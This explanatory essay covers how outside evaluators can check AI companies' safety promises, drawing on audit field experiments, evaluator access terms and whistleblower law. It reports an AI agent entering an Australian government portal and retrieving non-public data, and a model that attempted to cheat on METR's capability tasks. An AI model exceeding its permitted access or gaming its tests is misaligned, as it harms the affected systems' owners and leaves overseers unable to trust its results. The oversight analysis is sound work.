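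An experiment in Bangladesh measured how much workers' answers depend on how well they are protected. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, a 2023 working paper by Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, describes phone surveys of workers at a large clothing manufacturer. Some workers answered questions about harassment in the usual way. For others, the researchers used "hard garbling", in which a computer records a random share of the "no" answers as "yes". A manager who saw a "yes" could not tell whether that worker had reported harassment.

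| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Reported with garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1.5% | About 5.9% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | About 6.7% |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | About 14.4% |

The figures with garbling are estimates of what workers reported after the researchers had removed the false complaints. The calculation is simple. If the true share of "yes" answers is t and the computer changes a share g of the "no" answers, the recorded share is t + (1 − t) × g. Rearranging this gives:

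t = (recorded share − g) ÷ (1 − g)

If the computer changes 20% of the "no" answers to "yes" and 24% of the recorded answers are "yes", the true share of "yes" answers is 4 ÷ 80, or 5%.

Reports of physical and sexual harassment almost quadrupled, so an auditor who asked directly would have missed most of the cases workers were willing to report under better protection. The researchers also tried building rapport and removing information about which team a worker belonged to, but neither made a significant difference. This is a concern for evaluators who rely on a friendly manner and a promise of confidentiality. But garbling only works for yes-or-no questions to a fairly large group, so it can't protect someone who explains in an interview how a safeguard failed.

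An evaluator could measure the effect of the location in a similar way. Suppose 200 workers agree to take part, and the evaluator interviews a random half at the factory and the other half at a community centre. If 10% of the factory group and 30% of the community centre group report unpaid overtime, the location probably made a difference, because the 20-point gap would have a margin of error of about 11 points. This test would not remove the effect of coaching, because managers can coach workers before they go to either place.

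Workers who use identical phrases may have been coached. Asking about ordinary details can also help an evaluator detect coaching. A worker who has learned to say "we never work more than eight hours" may not have an answer ready for "What time did you get home last Friday?", and the evaluator can check the reply against delivery records or the company's bus timetable.

### Interview terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

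Outside evaluators interviewed AI company staff before any evaluator was embedded in a company. For its review of an Anthropic pilot risk report, METR (2025) used three kinds of non-public evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on such evidence. This helps readers, but they still have to trust METR's account of what employees said.

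The terms for evaluators inside the companies differ more on conversations with staff than on almost anything else:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the evaluators can talk to | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others |
| If another employee approaches them | The reported terms do not require METR to tell Anthropic | Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation |
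| Publishing what staff say | Anthropic has no veto but can remove narrow categories of information | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |

Even Anthropic's terms don't guarantee private interviews. According to CNA, METR proposed the day before Anthropic's announcement that AI developers should allow them, but the reported terms only permit staff to share information freely, and colleagues could still overhear them. METR has said that its report will describe its access and other limits, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, so readers should eventually be able to learn whether it met staff alone.

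Apollo's announcement, quoted by thezvi, describes an unusual publication rule. Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for three weeks. Apollo could find the gap in the logs and publish it, or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If the logs were missing and OpenAI declined to confirm the gap, Apollo could tell readers that it had heard something it was unable to use, but not that a monitor had been off.

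The rule has a sensible purpose, because employees can be wrong and evaluators should look for a second source anyway. But OpenAI controls both the confirmation and much of the material that could serve as independent proof. Asking for confirmation could also expose the source. If OpenAI has authorised 12 people to speak to Apollo and only two of them work on monitoring, a question about a monitor would suggest that one of those two was the source. Apollo could reduce this risk by asking about several facts at once, including some it already knows from documents. It could also publish how many confirmations it requested and how many OpenAI refused.

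### The case for limits and the case against

Companies worry most about their trade secrets. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Some conflict is inevitable, because information about how a company trains its models can be both commercially valuable and necessary for judging the models' risks.

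Anthropic is particularly concerned about revealing its model architecture, since the evaluators may also work for its rivals, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. It addresses this partly by binding METR's team to confidentiality and separating it from the rest of METR, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This protects secrets without giving managers a list of everyone who speaks to the evaluators.

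OpenAI's approval list is harder to justify on these grounds. The company could forbid staff to discuss certain secrets and still let Apollo talk to anyone. Choosing the interviewees also gives OpenAI some influence over what Apollo hears, even if it isn't trying to hide anything. A manager asked for a knowledgeable person will probably suggest someone articulate and reliable, and that may not be the person who spent a month complaining about a broken monitor. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", Boise State Public Radio reports, but a list the company draws up in advance will probably cover the subjects everyone already knows to ask about.

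Assessors can ask OpenAI to let them meet other employees or to confirm what they have heard, but neither request helps an employee who wants to speak to them without managers knowing.

Employees may also stay silent for reasons that the terms don't mention. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while collaborating with outsiders, and thezvi argues that this could discourage others from speaking. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, the remaining staff cannot easily tell what they are allowed to share. A written list of what they may tell evaluators, with a promise not to punish anyone who keeps to it, would help.

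### What whistleblower law protects

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected AI company employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

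The law also limits who can receive the report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Outside evaluators are not on the list, so an engineer who tells Apollo about a failed monitor would probably need some other protection, such as the company's permission to talk.

SB 53's whistleblower protection also leaves out contractors and employees in unrelated jobs, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Many broken safety promises would fall well below that threshold. An employee could still report that the company had violated its own published framework,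 because SB 53 makes that a breach of the law.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An evaluator can ask people who used the channel whether they received the updates. Dated copies of the updates would be a good second source.

Under the AI Act's timetable, the EU whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the Act since August 2026. The directive protects current staff, former employees and contractors, and lets them report directly to a public authority. It covers public disclosures only in limited circumstances, for example if an authority failed to act on an earlier report. Evaluators should explain such differences before an interview and suggest that anyone with a serious allegation see an independent lawyer first.

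### Outsiders who see a safeguard fail

People outside an AI company sometimes have direct evidence that a safeguard failed, and the company cannot choose or discipline them. If an AI agent breaks into someone else's system, the system's operator may have logs of what the agent did. The operator can also say when the company contacted them and what it disclosed.

A breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 illustrates how much such witnesses know. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it got into a portal for Medicare statistics run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister gave to parliament in November:

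| Date in eastern Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for cybersecurity tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline |
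| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States. OpenAI told Services Australia about the breach 83 days after it happened and at least 29 days after learning of it. The government was responsible for the further nine days it took to inform the Prime Minister's office.

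OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he also said staff had treated the matter as technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Wanting more facts could explain the delay, and treating the matter as technical could explain why the warning went to an inbox for tips instead of a minister.

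An evaluator could test the explanation for the delay by asking what OpenAI learned between 12 August and 10 September. Kwon's account would be convincing if OpenAI's investigators were finding new facts every few days, but not if they had finished by 15 August. Services Australia could not answer this, so the evaluator would need to see OpenAI's case notes or interview the people who worked on them.

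Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. This limits what evaluators can learn by interviewing victims of AI incidents, since victims can't report a breach they haven't noticed. For the same reason, an absence of complaints would have been weak evidence that OpenAI's safeguards were working that summer.

Once warned, Services Australia could check OpenAI's account against its own logs, but its early statements were not fully independent of that account. OpenAI's email said that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. A briefing for the minister on 18 September said much the same in similar words, while the agency's staff were still going through the logs to check that the model had done only what OpenAI described. A reader of both documents might count two sources when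 there was perhaps only one. The finished log review would be much better evidence than either document.

Affected organisations also have their own interests. On the same day, the agency's information security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. He may only have wanted time to fix the portal, but a public body can be as keen as the company to keep an embarrassing breach quiet. An evaluator should therefore not assume that a victim will volunteer everything.

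The hearing also produced new promises for a register. Kwon made a conditional promise that OpenAI would notify affected parties of an incident immediately, even before it fully understood what had happened. As an early example, he said OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, because an alarm now goes off when a model in training uses the internet in a way it should not. State officials could confirm when the message arrived, but only OpenAI's logs would show when the alarm went off. The register would also need to specify whether 48 hours counts as "immediately".

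At the same hearing, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company had found no similar cases involving Australian government systems, "and we have looked". KBC reports that Anthropic had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts. To weigh this evidence, an evaluator would ask how the company searched them and whether the same search would have caught OpenAI's agent. Orr also said Anthropic would tell the Australian authorities about any such activity within days, which is another conditional promise.

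A public hearing records what an executive says but gives junior staff no chance to contradict it. Evaluators can also interview people at the other organisations involved. According to Information Age, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents caused by its agents. An evaluator with a list of them could choose 30 at random and ask each when OpenAI warned it, what OpenAI said and whether that matched its own logs. If OpenAI refused to share the list, the evaluator could start with the organisations that have spoken publicly, but their cases would probably be the more serious ones.

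## Experiments on who does the checking and who pays for it

An evaluator can gather evidence well and still report what the client wants to read, especially if the client chose and pays the evaluator. Two large field experiments, in India and Indonesia, tested whether different arrangements would produce more honest reports and less cheating. Neither involved AI, but the results are worth comparing with the practices of AI companies, which currently choose their own evaluators and sometimes pay them.

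### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor's team visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

Each plant chose its auditor and negotiated the fee, so a firm that reported violations could expect to lose business to a more lenient one. Auditors had this incentive despite rules that looked strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

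*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the sample, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore probably skipped some measurements and made up the numbers.

### Four changes to the audits

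Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned an auditor at random |
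| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated fee | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Repeat measurements | None | Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of readings without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' |

The engineers measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically about ten days after the auditor. To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the engineers' reading from the auditor's. They divided the difference by the pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how much readings vary, so that they could average across pollutants measured in different units. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

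Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there had no reason to expect anyone to repeat their measurements, so comparing their measurements with the engineers' shows how honest ordinary audits were.

### What happened to false reports and pollution

The old system's auditors were not very honest. For airborne particles, they reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. An auditor who invents a reading has reason to put it just under the limit, because that keeps the plant out of trouble without looking suspiciously low.

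Under the old system, about 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed that the plant complied. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit.

Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, including 15 in the second year. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system. This suggests that the new system changed how firms reported, rather than just attracting more honest firms.

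About six months after the last audits, the researchers also measured pollution at plants in both groups, whether or not they had filed an audit report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because plants had cleaned up their wastewater. The effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

This reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the worst polluters had far more to lose from an honest report than other plants did. The regulator threatened closure or ordered a power cut in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was only slightly above.

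The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the effect. Capping the highest 1% of readings would reduce the effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue against capping them, since other samples from the same plants were also very high.

### Why nobody can tell which change mattered most

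Each plant under the new system got an assigned auditor, central payment and repeat measurements, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the changes. Duflo and colleagues say their sample was too small to estimate the effects separately. Testing every combination of the four changes would have split the plants into 16 groups of only about 30 each.

The changes probably also depend on one another. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could pocket the extra money. If engineers repeated some measurements but plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win customers. And if the regulator assigned auditors without setting the fee, some auditors might be unable to afford the laboratory tests.

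Pay for accuracy began a year after the other changes, so there is some evidence of its separate effect. At the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. The bonus is a likely cause, but no randomly chosen group stayed on flat pay that year, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed.

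Duflo and colleagues also warn that two years may be too short to see how people adapt. The engineers who repeated the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors. The researchers roughly estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but these figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

### Making an audit certain in Indonesian villages

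The villagers on Java who were poor judges of missing gravel were part of an experiment on how to stop people stealing it. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money. Normally, a village had about a 4% chance that the government's audit agency would check its project. After the villages had received their funding but before they started building, Olken told 283 of them that auditors would definitely come.

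He assigned the audits by subdistrict rather than by village, because officials in unaudited villages might have behaved better if they saw auditors in a neighboring one. Criminal charges were rare. Officials mainly risked embarrassment, since the auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

To find out how much money had gone missing, Olken estimated what each finished road had actually cost:

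1. Engineers dug samples out of the road to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel it contained.
2. Surveyors asked local suppliers what those materials cost.
3. They asked villagers what workers on the road had earned.
4. Olken compared the estimated cost with the village's accounts, item by item.

Builders lose some material even when nobody steals any, so his team measured normal losses by building several test roads where they knew there had been no theft. Suppose a village reported buying 100 cubic metres of gravel and the engineers found 72 in the road. If a tenth of the gravel was lost in building the test roads, the village's builders must have started with about 80 cubic metres, because 90% of 80 is 72. The missing amount would then be about 20 cubic metres rather than 28.

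Making the audit certain reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, and Olken calculated that the audits were worth their cost. But almost 20% of the money still went missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming.

The auditors' findings help explain this. Most were of faulty procedure rather than proof of theft, so officials could expect to get away with some stealing. Officials in audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, perhaps because this was a safer way to benefit than taking money. An evaluator who studies only the behaviour that auditors target could therefore overestimate how much an audit improves conduct.

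### Whether villagers can do the checking themselves

Olken also tested a cheaper approach, which was to involve more villagers in the public meetings where the village committees in charge of the roads had to explain their spending. Usually only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults came, mostly members of the local elite. In some villages, he had hundreds of invitations handed out. In others, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form, and someone summarised the completed forms at the meeting.

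Attendance rose by about 40%, and the forms produced hundreds of comments in each village. But the overall effect on missing spending was small and could have been due to chance. The invitations substantially reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, which made up about three quarters of spending. If greater participation cut missing wages by 12 percentage points, for example, total missing spending would fall by only 3 points.

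Workers have a strong reason to complain if someone takes part of their wages, but missing gravel harms each villager so little that everyone can leave the complaining to others.

The comment forms did reduce missing spending where schools, rather than village officials, handed them out. Officials could give the forms to their supporters, and an organisation under review could do the same with an evaluator's questionnaires if it distributes them.

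Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) later reanalysed this experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and reached a more favourable view of participation. They separated villages that had been promised an audit from those that had not. Olken had randomised the invitations independently of the audits, so villages with and without invitations can be compared fairly within each group. Of the 325 villages without a promised audit, 211 had received invitations, with or without comment forms, and 114 had not.

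Gonzalez and colleagues found that participation greatly reduced missing spending in the villages without a promised audit, but had no effect on it in audited villages. They argue that people make less effort to monitor officials when they know professional auditors will do it.

This working paper covers the same 608 villages, so it can't show whether community monitoring works elsewhere. Researchers who divide up old data are also more likely to find a pattern by chance. A new trial designed to test this explanation would be stronger evidence. But if the explanation is right, the original average understated what villagers can achieve where no auditor comes.

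### Choosing and paying the evaluators of AI companies

Like the plants in Gujarat, AI companies choose the outsiders who evaluate them. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to expose their flaws and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

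Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. For now, Anthropic is paying Accenture directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes Anthropic's view that eventually "funding should come from pooled or government sources". A pooled fund would be similar to the central pool in Gujarat.

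Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its Claude models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A harsh report could therefore put more than Accenture's evaluation contract at risk, since it could also discourage clients from buying services built on Claude.

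This doesn't show that Accenture will soften its findings. The firm can also work for other AI developers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, and that would make it less dependent on Anthropic. But the hope of being hired again was probably enough to make the Gujarat auditors underreport pollution without being told to.

On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter about what should count as independence. The Straits Times lists their minimum conditions:

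| Condition | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator | Appears to meet it |
| The evaluator has no other significant commercial business with them | Appears to fail it |
| The evaluator's pay does not depend on its findings | No reported term links the two |

METR pays for its own work at Anthropic and says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though OpenAI paid for the AI analysis in METR's Hugging Face investigation. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Readers could better judge an evaluator's independence if every evaluator listed its funders and its staff's financial and personal links to the companies it examines.

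Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators are supposed to be independent of the developer, for example by owning no shares in it and taking no money from it. Accenture would not meet the second condition while Anthropic pays for its work.

### What the Accord and auditor registration leave open

The White House Accord requires an independent external auditor or evaluator but does not define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A firm could even assess safety controls it had helped design. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest before work begins, and outside reviews of the assessors' quality.

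Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter accreditation rules could bring it customers. Her reading of the Accord is still correct, and readers can check it against the one-page text. Anyone compiling a commitment register therefore has no agreed test of whether an auditor was independent, but could record the auditor's other business with the audited company and let readers judge.

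California's 2026 laws on validating AI auditors could help to establish who is competent to audit. A public register would also let the state exclude auditors who file false reports, if it checks the reports. But in Gujarat, 29% of auditors' readings under the old system were false, even though the auditors were qualified and held state certificates that they could lose for cheating. So a register would also need to cover who selects and pays auditors, and someone would need to repeat some of their work.

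### Trying the Gujarat changes on AI audits

No experiment has tested the Gujarat system on AI evaluators. Someone could adapt each of the four changes, but each would raise a new difficulty:

| Change | Possible version for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A public body draws an evaluator from a list of qualified organisations | Few organisations can do the work |
| Central payment | Developers pay into a fund that hires evaluators | Someone independent has to run the fund and set the fees |
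| Repeat measurements | A second team repeats a random share of the tests | The company has to keep the same version of the model available |
| Pay for accuracy | Evaluators earn more if the second team confirms their results | An evaluator could lose money for finding a rare flaw that the second team missed |

Gujarat had 42 audit firms for a few hundred plants in the first year. There are only a handful of capable AI evaluators, so a random draw would often pick one that already knows the company, and two evaluators may share methods and former colleagues. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit AI companies, whose code and monitoring systems could take months to understand.

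Pollution is also easier to measure than AI safety. Two engineers can sample the same chimney and compare the results with a legal limit, whereas two AI evaluators may disagree about what to test. Repeat measurements would therefore work best for narrow questions, such as how often a product refuses a fixed set of dangerous requests. If the first team reports 97% refusals and the second gets 80% on the same version with the same settings, one of them has probably made a mistake. Repeat measurements would help less with broad judgements, such as whether a model might deceive its developers.

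The biggest difference may be the consequences of a bad report. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and the plants that cleaned up were the ones most likely to be cut off. The Accord has no penalties. Honest evaluators could still give the public better information, but the Gujarat results give little reason to expect companies to change their conduct if a bad report has no consequences for them.

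The road experiment suggests making some checks certain, as Illinois will do with annual audits from 2028, and checking more than paperwork. The Indonesian auditors mostly found procedural faults while a fifth of the money was still disappearing. An AI auditor who reads policies without testing the safeguards could make the same mistake.

Employees may also raise fewer concerns once evaluators arrive, as villagers may have done when they expected an audit. Companies could track the number of internal safety reports before and after the evaluators' arrival. A fall could mean either that employees had stopped speaking up or that there were fewer problems, so it would be a good reason to ask employees which was true.

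### Who decides what evaluators can publish

An honest evaluator is of limited use to the public if the company can block the report. If a company commissions ten evaluations and blocks publication of two of the three unfavourable ones, readers will see seven favourable reports out of eight, or 88%, when the true figure is 70%. They could detect this only if they knew there had been ten evaluations.

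In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But both companies were still pressing for strict control on 5 October, before Anthropic's position appeared to soften, according to people Reuters interviewed for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express).

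Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its work with evaluators, and that evaluators it already knew had control over their methods, their conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to remove confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

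The terms for publishing differ considerably:

| Arrangement | Does the evaluator need approval to publish? | What can the company remove? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier | Yes | The company can withhold approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | No | Limited redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier | No | Similar to the second tier, but the evaluator has employee-like access |
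| OpenAI's stated practice | Not for the full text | Confidential information |
| METR's June 2026 evaluation for OpenAI | Yes | Conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information |

NDTV reports that SecureBio, which is in Anthropic's first tier of evaluators, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review. A trial period is reasonable when a company is showing outsiders its secrets. But Anthropic decides who moves up, so an evaluator in the first tier has a reason to avoid upsetting it, much as the Gujarat auditors had a reason to please their clients. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing the criteria for promotion in advance and limiting them to things like competence and security.

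Under an earlier arrangement, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol. METR disclosed this when it published the evaluation in June 2026. It said both sides informally understood the review to cover only confidential information and trade secrets, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block some conclusions, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

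The same post shows why control over wording matters. METR estimated the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, but more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published both figures and considered neither reliable. A company that could choose between them could make its model look far more or less capable without changing any test results.

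OpenAI seems to have changed the Hugging Face report's structure, tone and emphasis as well as removing non-public information, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarises Reuters' reporting. The researchers said that the main findings stayed the same, but such changes can still make a serious finding easier to overlook, for example by moving it from the summary to page 60. Evaluators could publish a list of the changes a company requested, with the secrets left out.

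### Trade secrets and the evaluators' answer

The Indian Express reports that negotiators discussed two ways to stop evaluators from taking secrets to a rival: having company employees watch them at work, and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second seems more reasonable, because an evaluating organization can still compare companies by using separate teams, while employees may say less to an evaluator if a colleague is watching.

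Evaluators accept that companies need some protection. METR called it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property, and argued that evaluators can learn more if companies can share technical details in confidence. It objects more to restrictions that readers can't see. According to NDTV, METR proposed in October that companies should let evaluators publish promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access.

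Suppose METR finds that a company's training method encouraged a model to deceive people. The details of the method could help a competitor, but readers need to know that the company used it and how it affected the model. METR could publish the finding without those details. If the company also wanted the finding removed, a third party with access to the full report could decide whether removing it was justified.

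Anthropic's current terms, as reported, don't provide for such a referee, but they let METR say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. This protection is useful as long as METR is willing to use it. OpenAI's practice of letting evaluators disclose major redactions is weaker if the company also decides which redactions count as major. Neither arrangement helps if a company stops an evaluation before there is a report to redact, so an evaluator should announce each evaluation when it begins, with its subject and the date by which it expects to publish.

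## A worked evaluation plan for one deployed AI system

Marlpit is an invented company, and everything about it here, including the results, is an illustration. It has 800 employees and sells an AI assistant through four routes: its own app, a programming interface for other businesses, and two cloud providers. In its safety framework, Marlpit promises to:

- run three named tests before each major release, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception
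- keep a misuse filter active on every access route
- report serious incidents to the customers affected within 15 days
- pause deployment if a model completes 60% of the tasks in the cyberattack test
- give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and protect them from retaliation.

A team of evaluators wants to find out whether Marlpit kept these promises in 2027.

### Setting review dates for a system with no end

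Marlpit may sell its assistant for ten years and change it every week, so the evaluators can't wait for the work to finish, as they could with a housing estate. They have to choose their own dates, and Homewood and colleagues discuss three ways of doing this.

Ad hoc reviews happen whenever the company commissions them. They suit a first attempt, but the company can wait until its records look good. Time-based reviews happen at fixed intervals, usually once a year. Outsiders know when to expect them, but so do staff, who may tidy up just beforehand. Event-based reviews follow a trigger such as a major release or a serious incident. Staff may take more care if they expect a review at each release, but a company that released nothing for 18 months could go unchecked all that time.

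Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend checking each thing as often as it tends to change. A company's governance changes slowly, so an annual or half-yearly check may be enough, while its filter settings can change overnight. Marlpit's plan therefore combines fixed dates with events:

| Date or trigger | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Save the framework and fix the meaning of each promise |
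| One random day each week | Test the filter on all four routes |
| Each major release | Check the named tests and rerun some of them |
| End of March, June and September | Publish a progress report |
| 31 December 2027 | Close the review period |
| January and February 2028 | Draw the incident sample, finish interviews and publish the verdicts |

The quarterly reports follow a recommendation in GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from a research centre on AI governance.

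The evaluators use a cut-off of 31 December in place of a completion date. If Marlpit discovers an incident on 20 December, it has until 4 January to report it, so the evaluators can't call the report late at the cut-off. They sample only incidents that Marlpit discovered by 16 December and leave the rest for the next review.

Verdicts also need to expire when the conditions behind them change, as Brundage and colleagues propose. If Marlpit opens a fifth access route in March 2028, the 2027 verdict on the filter doesn't cover that route.

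### Freezing the wording

On 4 January, the evaluators and Marlpit agree in writing on what the unclear words mean. The evaluators publish these definitions and the test for each promise before they see any results, a practice scientists call pre-registration.

Whether an incident report is on time can depend on whether the deadline runs from the incident or from its discovery, and descriptions of California's SB 53 differ on this. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, describes the law's deadline as 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee describes the bill's deadline as 15 days from the incident. Suppose an incident happens on 1 March, and Marlpit discovers it on 20 March and tells customers on 30 March. The report is on time if the deadline runs from discovery, which was 10 days earlier,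 but two weeks late if it runs from the incident, which was 29 days earlier.

Marlpit's plan counts time from discovery, meaning the moment any employee had enough information to reasonably believe that a serious incident had occurred. The evaluators look for the earliest sign of this in messages and support tickets, because someone filling in a form later could enter a more convenient date.

"Serious" needs a definition too. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, the incidents that SB 53 covers involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Marlpit would probably have none of those to sample. Its own framework uses a broader definition, which includes any safeguard failure that exposes a customer's data or systems. Marlpit had logged 600 serious incidents under that definition by 16 December.

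The other definitions are:

| Term | Agreed meaning |
|---|---|
| Major release | A new model, or an update that gives an existing model a new tool |
| Active filter | Blocks at least 95% of a fixed set of plainly harmful requests |
| Pause | Withdraw the model from all four routes within 24 hours |
| Retaliation | Dismissal, demotion, lost pay or removal from a project because of a report |

### Choosing the reviewers and what they can see

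Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer. The big accounting firms know how to check compliance and protect secrets, but they know little about the most advanced AI. Evaluation firms such as METR understand advanced AI but are weaker at checking compliance and protecting secrets. Consulting firms resemble the accounting firms but have less experience with compliance reviews. Specialist AI auditors mostly examine products built on other companies' models, and security auditors know more about computer systems than about governance. Law firms are good at interviews, and legal privilege can keep their findings confidential, which may suit a company but is a problem if the results are meant to be public.

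Marlpit's plan combines an accounting firm with an evaluation firm, as Homewood and colleagues suggest. The accounting firm checks incidents and staff records, and the evaluation firm tests the models and the filter. When two firms share a job, each can blame the other for a mistake, so the accounting firm leads the review and signs the whole report. Neither firm sells Marlpit anything else.

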